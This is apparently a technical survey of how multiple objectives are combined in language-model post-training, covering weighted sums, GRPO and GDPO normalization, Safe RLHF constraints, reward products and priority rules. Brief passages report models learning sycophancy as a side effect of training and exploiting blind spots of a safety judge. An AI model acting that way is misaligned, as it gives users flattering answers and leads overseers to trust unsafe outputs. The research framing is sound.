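When each objective has its own prompts, its share of the training data acts as its weight. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that sampling a dataset more often has the same effect as raising the weight on its loss if every step uses all the data. With small batches, sampling more often gives less noisy gradients than raising the weight. Suppose 1% of the examples concern harmlessness and the developer wants them to count for half. Without resampling, each harmlessness example needs a weight of 50. Most batches then contain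 few of these examples, and when one does appear, it dominates the batch's gradient. If every example's gradient has the same length before weighting, the average squared length of the weighted gradients is about 25 times that of the resampled ones.

Li, Xu and colleagues trained translation models on a common and a rare language pair. They found that the models learned the rare pair faster when it was sampled more often than when its loss was given more weight, though both methods eventually reached the same validation loss. Heavy sampling also made the model overfit the rare pair before it had finished learning the common one. The later rounds of HH-RLHF carry a similar risk because they contain 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. Sampling the two equally would repeat each harmlessness comparison 37 times for every pass over the helpfulness data.

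### The best model for a weighted reward

The exact solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO holds for any reward, so a weighted sum can take the place of the single one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

Only the ratios $w_i/\beta$ matter, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the drift penalty $\beta$. A developer who adds a new reward without reducing the other weights therefore lets the model move further from the reference.

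If the weights sum to one, and $\pi_i^*$ is the optimal model for objective $i$ alone with the same $\beta$, then $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\prod_i(\pi_i^*)^{w_i}$, a weighted geometric mean of the single-objective models. An answer that one objective makes extremely improbable therefore stays improbable unless the other objectives greatly raise its probability. The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers, but a real network shares its parameters between prompts and can only approximate $\pi^*$.

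### Normalizing before or after the sum

GRPO usually adds up the rewards for each answer and then normalizes the totals within the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt, and two objectives each award 0 or 1. On one prompt the totals are 0 and 1, and on another they are 0 and 2. After normalization, both pairs have advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (with the sample standard deviation), although the better answer on the second prompt meets both objectives rather than one.

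Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. For answer $j$,

$$A_j=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{i,j}-\text{mean}_i}{\text{std}_i},$$

where the mean and standard deviation of reward $i$ come from the group. GDPO then normalizes these sums across the whole batch. Before that last step, the first pair still has advantages of ±0.71, and the second now has ±1.41.

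Differences can also disappear within a group. The table applies both formulas to four answers, with equal weights and the population standard deviation.

| Helpful | Safe | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that answers with the same weighted total always get the same advantage if the rewards are summed before they are normalized, but generally don't if each reward is normalized first. One exception is a group of three answers with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The two sets of normalized rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero, although Liu and colleagues, who give this example, state that GDPO gives the answers non-zero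 advantages.

GRPO may also be right to treat the first three answers in the table alike, since a developer who values helpfulness and safety equally would consider those answers equally good. GDPO separates them because dividing by the standard deviation turns the weight $w_i$ into $w_i/\text{std}_i$, which differs from prompt to prompt and is largest for the objective that varies least. An unsafe answer gets a safety advantage of −3.87 if it is the only one among 16, compared with −1 if half of them are unsafe. A developer may want this for safety, but a noisy score with a tiny spread is amplified in the same way.

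GDPO outperformed GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Dropping the standard deviation from GRPO, as Dr. GRPO does, produced no correctly formatted answers. For maths, they rewarded correct answers and staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 29.8% of AIME problems and exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time. GRPO cut the overruns to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%, while GDPO cut them to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%.

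Other tests found smaller gains or none. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with seven rewards and measured the average share of problems solved across four tests. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, records four failed attempts to normalize each reward separately and attributes two of the failures to a diluted correctness signal. Another attempt ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against the method itself.

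Hu, Jing and colleagues also point out that the variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. When two rewards conflict, their negative covariance shrinks GRPO's denominator and enlarges the advantages. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.95 when their correlation is 0.8, and 0.32 when it is −0.8. GRPO therefore magnifies a given difference in total reward three times as much in the second case. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations so that a reward with a large numerical range doesn't dominate the denominator. Models trained with CorrGRPO solved 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points more of the coding problems than those trained with GRPO, but conflict still enlarges the advantages.

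Normalization can also make weights ineffective. In GRPO, if only one reward varies within a group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. For example, when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, only the length reward varies, so it has the same influence at any positive weight. Prompts that carry a single reward, such as those labelled only for safety, can be weighted only through their share of the training data. The cancellation may partly explain why, in Liu and colleagues' tests of a seven-billion-parameter model, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. But the cancellation can't explain why GDPO, which applies the weights after normalizing, behaved in much the same way. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a model pursues the easier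 objective first, almost regardless of the weights. They got better control by giving the length reward only to correct answers.

### What a weighted sum can miss

Three answers to a prompt might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on helpfulness and harmlessness. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the third answer never has the highest total, although neither of the others dominates it.

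On average, this is no loss, because a model that alternates between the two extreme answers averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.45, 0.45) on both objectives. But in the paracetamol case, half the users would get a dangerous figure and half would get a bare refusal. A safe answer to one user doesn't make up for a dangerous answer to another, so a developer who needs every answer to be acceptable would prefer the third answer.

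Research on multi-objective decision-making distinguishes the two standards. Let $f$ be a function that combines the scores into an overall value. The first standard applies $f$ to the average scores, and the second applies $f$ to each outcome and then averages the results. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends the first when the average over many runs determines the value, and the second when each run matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds that the choice matters for preferences about risk or fairness. If $f$ is the smaller of the two scores, alternating is worth 0.5 by the first standard and 0 by the second, while the third answer is worth 0.45 by both. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar case, in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has a combined value of zero in every episode.

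A weighted sum gives the same result whether it is computed for each answer and then averaged, or computed from the average score on each objective. No choice of weights can therefore express the requirement that each answer be acceptable, although products and constraints can.

With the drift penalty, the optimal model still gives the third answer some of the time. If the weights are equal and the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, it does so 23% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.3% of the time at $\beta=0.01$. At $\beta=0.1$, the third answer can even be the most likely one if the reference model already makes it at least 1.65 times as probable as each of the others, in which case the compromise comes from the reference model and not from the weights.

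Training on a weighted sum can also miss balanced solutions because the network has limited capacity. Hu, Xian and colleagues prove that in narrow linear networks, some Pareto optimal points that balance the tasks do not minimize any weighted sum of the losses. They suggest choosing at random between several trained models, which improves the average result but again leaves individual answers unbalanced.

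### The covariance rule

Lu and Jiang derive a rule for which objectives improve when a model trains on a combined score $s$. They consider one step that maximizes the average score with a penalty for drifting from the current model $p$. By the closed form above, the new probabilities are proportional to $p(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta s(x,y)}$, where $\eta$ is one over the penalty weight and acts as a step size. For small $\eta$, the step multiplies each answer's probability by about $1+\eta(s-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average score for that prompt. The average reward on objective $m$ then changes by

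$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_y(r_m,s)\big]$$

plus terms of order $\eta^2$. An objective improves if the answers with higher combined scores also tend to do better on that objective. Lu and Jiang show that the rule survives the clipping in GRPO and PPO as long as clipping removes little of the gradient.

For a weighted sum of two rewards with standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the covariance for objective 1 is $w_1\sigma_1^2+w_2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$. It is negative when

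$$\rho<-\frac{w_1\sigma_1}{w_2\sigma_2}.$$

The condition has the same form as the one for gradients, except that the correlation replaces the cosine and the spread of the rewards replaces the gradients' lengths. The objective whose weighted reward varies less among the model's own answers is the one at risk.

Lu and Jiang illustrate the rule with a model that has only two answers to a prompt, one good and one bad for objective $m$. If $p$ is the probability of the bad answer, each step changes its log-odds by $\eta(s_{\text{bad}}-s_{\text{good}})$, and the covariance is

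$$p(1-p)(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})(s_{\text{good}}-s_{\text{bad}}).$$

Suppose one answer to a maths problem is right but long and unclear, and another is wrong but short and clear. With equal weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness, the right answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3. If the model starts with a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, ten steps at $\eta=1$ raise that chance to 76%. Average accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.24, while the combined score rises from 0.37 to 0.59. The right answer would score higher only if accuracy had more than half the total weight.

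*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an exact version for steps of any size. Let $\omega$ be the ratio of an answer's probability after the step to its probability before. For any trait that depends only on the text, its average changes by exactly $\text{Cov}(\omega,\text{trait})$. This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. The trait need not be part of the reward, so it can change even when its objective has zero weight.

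They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic problems whose prompts suggested an answer, and rewarded only correctness. They measured sycophancy as the effect of an incorrect hint on the model's choice. The covariances, summed over 100 updates, closely followed separate measurements of the change in sycophancy. Because the equation is an identity, this agreement shows that samples can track such a trait during training. Predicting the change in advance would require knowing $\omega$ before the step.

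### Nine ways of combining objectives

Lu and Jiang then tested nine existing algorithms. Five combine rewards, using equal fixed weights, weights that change during training, constraints, or one of two other rules. The other four, including MGDA, combine gradients. They ran these nine and their new method, COVER, on three small models, for a total of 30 runs on MATH-500, a set of maths problems.

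They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improved. By this definition, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of these runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used Qwen3-1.7B with equal fixed weights. With GRPO in place of an unclipped algorithm, the count was 21 of 30, again almost all on Qwen2.5. Interference therefore depended more on the model than on the method of combining the objectives.

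To check whether reinforcement learning alone was to blame, they trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on each objective separately:

| Objectives rewarded | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
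| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy fell more than twice as far from its peak in joint training as it did when the model was trained on accuracy alone. Most of the fall therefore comes from training on the objectives together, even though their gradients rarely conflicted. Joint training mainly improved brevity. It added little clarity, because training on accuracy by itself raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89.

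The conciseness reward probably explains much of this. An answer earns it by being shorter than the average of all answers so far in training, so the target falls as the model's answers get shorter. A fixed limit, such as Liu and colleagues' 4,000 tokens, stops rewarding further cuts once the model meets it. The differences between models fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while its answers settled at about 650 tokens. Four other models with seven or eight billion parameters shortened their answers to about 100 tokens, and their accuracy fell from its peak or ended below its starting value.

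The covariance rule explains these results less well. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though the covariance was negative on less than 1% of prompts. The pass rate on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 0.57 to 0.42 even though the covariance was not negative on any prompt. The rule also wrongly predicted a decline on PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness had a slightly negative average covariance but rose from 0.39 to 0.72.

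Lu and Jiang attribute the missed declines to the rule describing only one small step. Another possible reason is that their derivation changes the answers to each prompt independently, whereas training a network on one prompt also affects its answers to others. The covariance may be positive on easy problems, where short answers can be right as well as concise, and it is close to zero on hard problems that the model almost never solves, because accuracy barely varies there. Learning to answer briefly on easy problems could then lower accuracy on problems of medium difficulty without a negative covariance appearing anywhere.

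They also offer a theory of why some models are affected more, based on the shape of the combined objective around its maximum. For example, training can stall near a solution that favours the easy objectives if the model gives little probability to the best answer. The quantities in the theory require too much computation for a language model, so the experiments don't test the theory.

### Adjusting the weights by covariance

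COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting) uses the covariance as a warning signal. After each batch, it updates a running average $\bar c_m$ of the covariance between objective $m$'s reward and the clipped advantages that drive the update. If the average is below a target $c_m^*$, it raises the objective's weight:

$$\lambda_m\leftarrow\lambda_m\,\exp\big(\eta_\lambda\,\max(0,\,c_m^*-\bar c_m)\big).$$

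The method never lowers a weight, although an objective's share of the total falls when other weights rise. It adds almost no computation because it doesn't need a separate gradient for each objective. The table shows how the target for accuracy affected the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on MATH-500.

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
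| 0 (equal fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The covariance for accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16. Setting a target inside that range did not help. The covariance did not reach targets of 0.20 and above, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. In these runs, COVER acted more like a schedule of rising weights than a response to warnings, and a developer could write such a schedule without measuring covariance.

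Lu and Jiang compared COVER with unequal fixed weights only on IFEval. COVER scored 0.714 for following instructions, and its own average weights, held fixed, scored 0.676. They take this as a sign that timing matters. But equal weights scored 0.693 with a standard deviation of 0.039, so the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

COVER had its clearest success on Qwen3-1.7B, where accuracy fell 0.04 from its peak, compared with 0.20 for equal weights, and ended at 0.65, the highest of all ten methods. On MBPP, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but the programs were longer. It could not stop a sudden collapse on XSum, a summarization test, where coverage of the reference summary fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER as summaries shrank to about four words or word fragments. Coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, and by then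 COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%.

The best target also depends on the model. For the seven-billion-parameter model, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45. A target of 0.40, which was best for the small model, made the fall by step 210 larger than it was with equal weights.

### What the rewards measured

Simple rules produced all the rewards in these experiments except harmlessness. On MATH-500, "clarity" means a boxed final answer and at least two list items or words such as "first" and "then". Helpfulness on IFEval is the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1. Lu and Jiang chose these rules to avoid the errors of learned reward models, and they justify the word count by citing earlier findings that much of the gain from preference training comes from longer answers. But a word count rewards padding as much as useful advice,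 and it conflicts with conciseness by definition.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a toxic-language classifier scored harmlessness, which was already 0.999 before training and stayed there. The classifier also measures the wrong thing for most safety purposes, since a polite and accurate statement of a dangerous paracetamol dose contains no toxic language. The study shows that accuracy can suffer when a model also trains for brevity, but it provides little evidence about trade-offs between helpfulness and real harmlessness.

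The saturated score also exposed a weakness in COVER. A reward that hardly varies has a covariance close to zero, whether the objective is failing or already satisfied. COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from a third of the total to about 70%, although there was nothing left to improve.

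## Constraints, priorities and products of rewards

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. To prevent this, a developer can set a limit on harm, multiply the helpfulness and harmlessness scores so that a harmful answer earns nothing, or put harmlessness first and use helpfulness only to choose among the answers that remain.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats harmlessness as a constraint instead of a second reward. Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model $r$. The harmlessness data trained a cost model $c$, whose score rises with harm.

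A limit on cost requires a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide, so Dai and colleagues added the safety labels to the cost model's loss. The extra term is $-\log\sigma(z\,c(x,y))$, where $z=+1$ for an unsafe answer and $z=-1$ for a safe one. Each label then acts as a comparison between the answer and an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero, so a positive cost means the answer is probably unsafe.

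They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le \ell.$$

The limit $\ell$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. To enforce it, they used a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on cost. Leaving out the drift penalty and an extra imitation loss, the two updates are

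$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{1+\lambda}\nabla_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c]\big),\qquad \ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-\ell\big).$$

The model trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the average is below it. The third round started at $\lambda=1$ with $\alpha=0.04$. If the average cost were 2, then 0, then −5, $\lambda$ would change as follows.

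| Update | Average cost | Distance above the limit of −3 | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.26 |

If an answer earns 1.3 more reward than the alternative but adds 1 to the cost, training favours it as long as the multiplier on the cost is below 1.3. Training therefore favours the answer at the starting multiplier of 1 and at 1.22, favours the alternative at 1.41, and favours the answer again when the multiplier falls to 1.26.

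Once the multiplier settles, the model trains on a weighted sum with a fixed weight, so setting a limit is a way to find that weight. In the idealized problem with a drift penalty, a developer who knew the final multiplier could use it from the start and get the same best model. Dai and colleagues nonetheless found that Safe RLHF beat all seven fixed weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Either the changing multiplier helped training, or the best fixed weight lay between the ones they tested.

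"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its answers harmful at the start and 2.45% at the end. In human comparisons, its Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The limit on harmfulness can't explain all of the improvement, because every round used new comparisons and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model.

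### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier keeps rising until the average cost falls to the limit. By then it is usually too high, and it pushes the cost well below the limit before the multiplier itself has fallen enough.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a model that has two answers. The risky one earns a reward of 1 and the safe one earns 0, and the limit allows the risky answer 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, so the best model is the reference model, and the correct multiplier is 1. Their example uses a step size of 0.6 for both updates. Starting at the reference model with a multiplier of zero, and computing each update from the previous step's values, gives this path:

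| Step | Share of risky answers | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.09 |
| 9 | 65% | 1.98 |
| 12 | 18% | 2.32 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 1.11 |

The multiplier passes its correct value at step 6 and keeps climbing because the model is still far over the limit. Close to the solution, the swings grow by about 2% per step. They would shrink by about 1.5% per step if each step updated the model first and then used the new model to update the multiplier.

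Standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average over all the steps, but developers deploy the last model. Li, Ju and Shroff address this by updating the multiplier with a forecast, $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current distance above the limit. In the Safe RLHF example, the second update would use $2\times3-5=1$ instead of 3, because the cost is already falling. They tested this on Alpaca-7B with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models. Their method met the safety limit and kept competitive rewards, while the standard updates ended with worse safety. They deliberately chose large steps that destabilize the standard method, so the test doesn't show how much a forecast helps at ordinary step sizes.

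### What a limit on the average permits

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two prompts, where one answer has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average cost of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

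The same thing happens with three answers that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on helpfulness and harmlessness. If average harmlessness must be at least 0.45, the most helpful policy gives the first answer 55% of the time, the second 45% of the time, and never gives the balanced third answer. Its average helpfulness is 0.55, compared with 0.45 for a policy that always gives the third answer.

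*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test that may show this effect. Training Mistral-7B with Safe RLHF on PKU-SafeRLHF raised its helpfulness score from 2.33 to 5.02, but the share of harmless answers fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. The average harmlessness score was already positive before training, at 1.78. If the limit was zero, the model met it from the start even though nearly a third of its answers were harmful, and nothing would have pushed the multiplier up.

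Peng and colleagues replace the cost $c$ with $\max(c,0)$, so that very safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), trains only on helpfulness when an answer is safe and adds the cost penalty when it isn't.

| Alpaca-7B | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
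| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Safe RLHF's average cost was far below zero, but over 9% of its answers were still unsafe. RePO was trained against the same cost model that produced these figures, so GPT-4's ratings, mostly on other prompts, are better evidence. They show a larger gain than the cost model does, but a much lower level of safety.

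RePO's penalty weight grows whenever a batch contains an unsafe answer, and it never falls. A language model gives every answer some probability, so it cannot meet a strict requirement that all answers be safe, and the weight tends towards a cap the developer sets. That cap then determines how helpful an unsafe answer must be to outweigh its penalty.

Other methods keep a limit but change what it covers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's and penalizes the trained model for putting more probability on high costs. Unlike a limit on the average, this directly targets rare but very harmful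 answers.

### Limits in GRPO

GRPO can cancel the multiplier. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a two-billion-parameter vision-language model with a 10% limit on helping with harmful requests and another on refusing harmless ones. On a harmful prompt, the reward including the penalty is $1-(1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the judged probability that the answer gives harmful help. GRPO's normalization cancels the factor $1+\lambda$, as it does the weight on any single reward. The harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the model gave harmful help on 10.2% of held-out adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO with no limit.

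*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) normalizes each objective separately before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does with fixed weights. With this change, the multiplier affected the gradient, and Han's rate of harmful help fell to 7.6%. Correcting errors in the safety score lowered the rate further.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product of scores in training GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which replaced training the model either to comply fully or to refuse. The earlier approach depended on guessing the user's intent. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request sounded like engineering, but refused a request for the same facts that was worded more suspiciously.

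Safe-completion training first uses supervised examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each final response for helpfulness $h$ and for compliance with OpenAI's safety policy $s$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. In the paracetamol case, suppose the bare figure scores $h=0.9$ and $s=0$, a flat refusal scores $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and the reply that recommends a poisons line scores $h=0.6$ and $s=0.95$. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.57.

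In the three-answer example, the products are 0, 0 and about 0.20, so the balanced answer scores highest. Alternating between the other two still earns 0, because training multiplies each answer's scores before averaging across answers. With a drift penalty of $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three equally often, the optimal model gives the balanced answer 79% of the time, compared with 23% under equal weights.

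The value of improving one score depends on the other:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial h}=s,\qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial s}=h.$$

For an answer with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.05$, adding 0.1 to helpfulness raises the reward by 0.005, while adding 0.1 to safety raises it by 0.09. As safety nears zero, the incentive to be more helpful disappears. Likewise, a useless answer gains almost nothing from being safer. If every sampled answer to a prompt scores zero on safety, all the rewards are zero and GRPO gets no training signal. The supervised examples make this less likely by teaching the model acceptable replies first.

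A product still allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness. An answer with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.6$ scores 0.54, which beats the 0.5 scored by a fully safe answer with $h=0.5$. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a minimum safety score or a steeper penalty for low safety.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training by training two otherwise matched models with a setup like that of o4-mini. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety stayed similar on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity. On a scale from 1 to 4, the helpfulness of safe answers rose slightly for benign and dual-use requests and by more than one point for malicious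 ones. Part of the gain on malicious requests comes from the scale, which gives a hard refusal 1 and general safety advice 2.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show whether multiplying the two scores helped, because Yuan and colleagues also changed the supervised examples and didn't test a weighted sum of the same scores.

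### Putting trustworthiness first

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines priority alignment as meeting a threshold on a primary objective, such as harmlessness or honesty, before improving a secondary one, such as helpfulness. Its method, Self-Priority Alignment, needs no human labels. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each on both objectives and uses the scored answers to write an improved one. A filter then discards improved answers that don't beat all the others on both scores. It also discards sets of answers whose scores vary too much or not at all.

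The training pairs do not use the threshold. They rank answer $a$ above answer $b$ if $a$ has the higher primary score, or if the primary scores are equal and $a$ has the higher secondary score. An answer scoring 10 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness therefore beats one scoring 9 and 8, although the second would win with a threshold of 9. In the three-answer example, (0, 1) wins under the strict order, while the balanced answer would win with a threshold of 0.45.

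Two details limit the effect of the strict order. An improved answer that passes the filter is better than the original answers on both objectives, so the priority rule only matters for pairs of original answers. Training also weights each pair by the difference between the two answers' total scores, raised to a chosen power. If one answer scores 10 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness and the other scores 5 and 10, the first is preferred because it is safer. But their totals are equal, so the pair has zero weight and the large difference in safety has no effect on training.

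Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and used GPT-4o as the judge. Harmlessness rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14. For honesty, they trained and tested on HoneSet, where the honesty score rose from 6.30 to 7.75 and helpfulness barely changed. On WildGuard, a safety dataset the harmlessness-trained model hadn't trained on, its harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but its helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. A version using an ordinary DPO loss on the same kind of pairs scored higher on both, at 9.57 and 6.25. They did not compare pairs ranked by the strict order with pairs ranked by a weighted total, so the improvements may come more from the rewritten answers than from the priority rule.

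### Decisions and errors in the safety score

The developer has to make a different judgement for each rule, and the same error in the safety score has different effects under each one. The last column shows the effect when the score is 0.1 too high for every answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | What the developer decides | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | How much helpfulness is worth a unit of safety | None, because the constant cancels |
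| Limit on the average | The average level of safety required | The true average can be 0.1 below the limit |
| Limit on each answer | The lowest acceptable score and the largest penalty | Answers up to 0.1 below the limit pass |
| Product | What counts as zero on each score | A wholly unsafe answer keeps a tenth of its helpfulness reward |
| Strict order | Which objective comes first | None, because the order stays the same |
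| Priority with a threshold | The order and the threshold | Answers up to 0.1 below the threshold pass |

Doubling every safety score can change the ranking under a weighted sum but not under a product. A product, like a limit, needs scores with a fixed zero, which comparisons alone don't provide. Random errors matter most under a strict priority order, where a mistaken difference of 0.01 in safety can outweigh any difference in helpfulness.

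Han's experiments show that a constant scoring error can make a limit impossible to meet. If a scorer overstates the rate of some bad behaviour by $b$, a limit of $\varepsilon$ holds the true rate to $\varepsilon-b$. Han's scorer overstated refusals of harmless requests by 0.16, so a limit of 0.10 required a true rate of −0.06. The multiplier therefore kept pushing against refusals even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests, and this also weakened the limit on harm. After Han corrected the scores with 200 labelled answers per question, harmful help fell from 7.6% to 4.8%. Refusals of harmless requests were 4.0% on a set of 100 prompts, up from 1.3% under ordinary GRPO, but at most 2% on a larger set of 400.

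Correcting the average can't fix a judge that rates a harmful answer as safe with high confidence. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability of a safety label. Jev rated 30 of 267 harmful answers (11.2%) as safe with high confidence, and never rated a harmless answer as harmful with high confidence. Those harmful answers would count as safe under a limit or a threshold, and would keep their full helpfulness reward if the rewards were multiplied.

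Lee and colleagues then trained language models against judges of this kind. When the reward was Jev's probability, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, according to a separate safety classifier. When they converted the probability to a pass or fail at 0.5, that amount rose in both runs. Two runs are few, but they suggest that a hard threshold makes a judge's blind spots easier to exploit than a graded score does.

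## How gradient surgery changes an update

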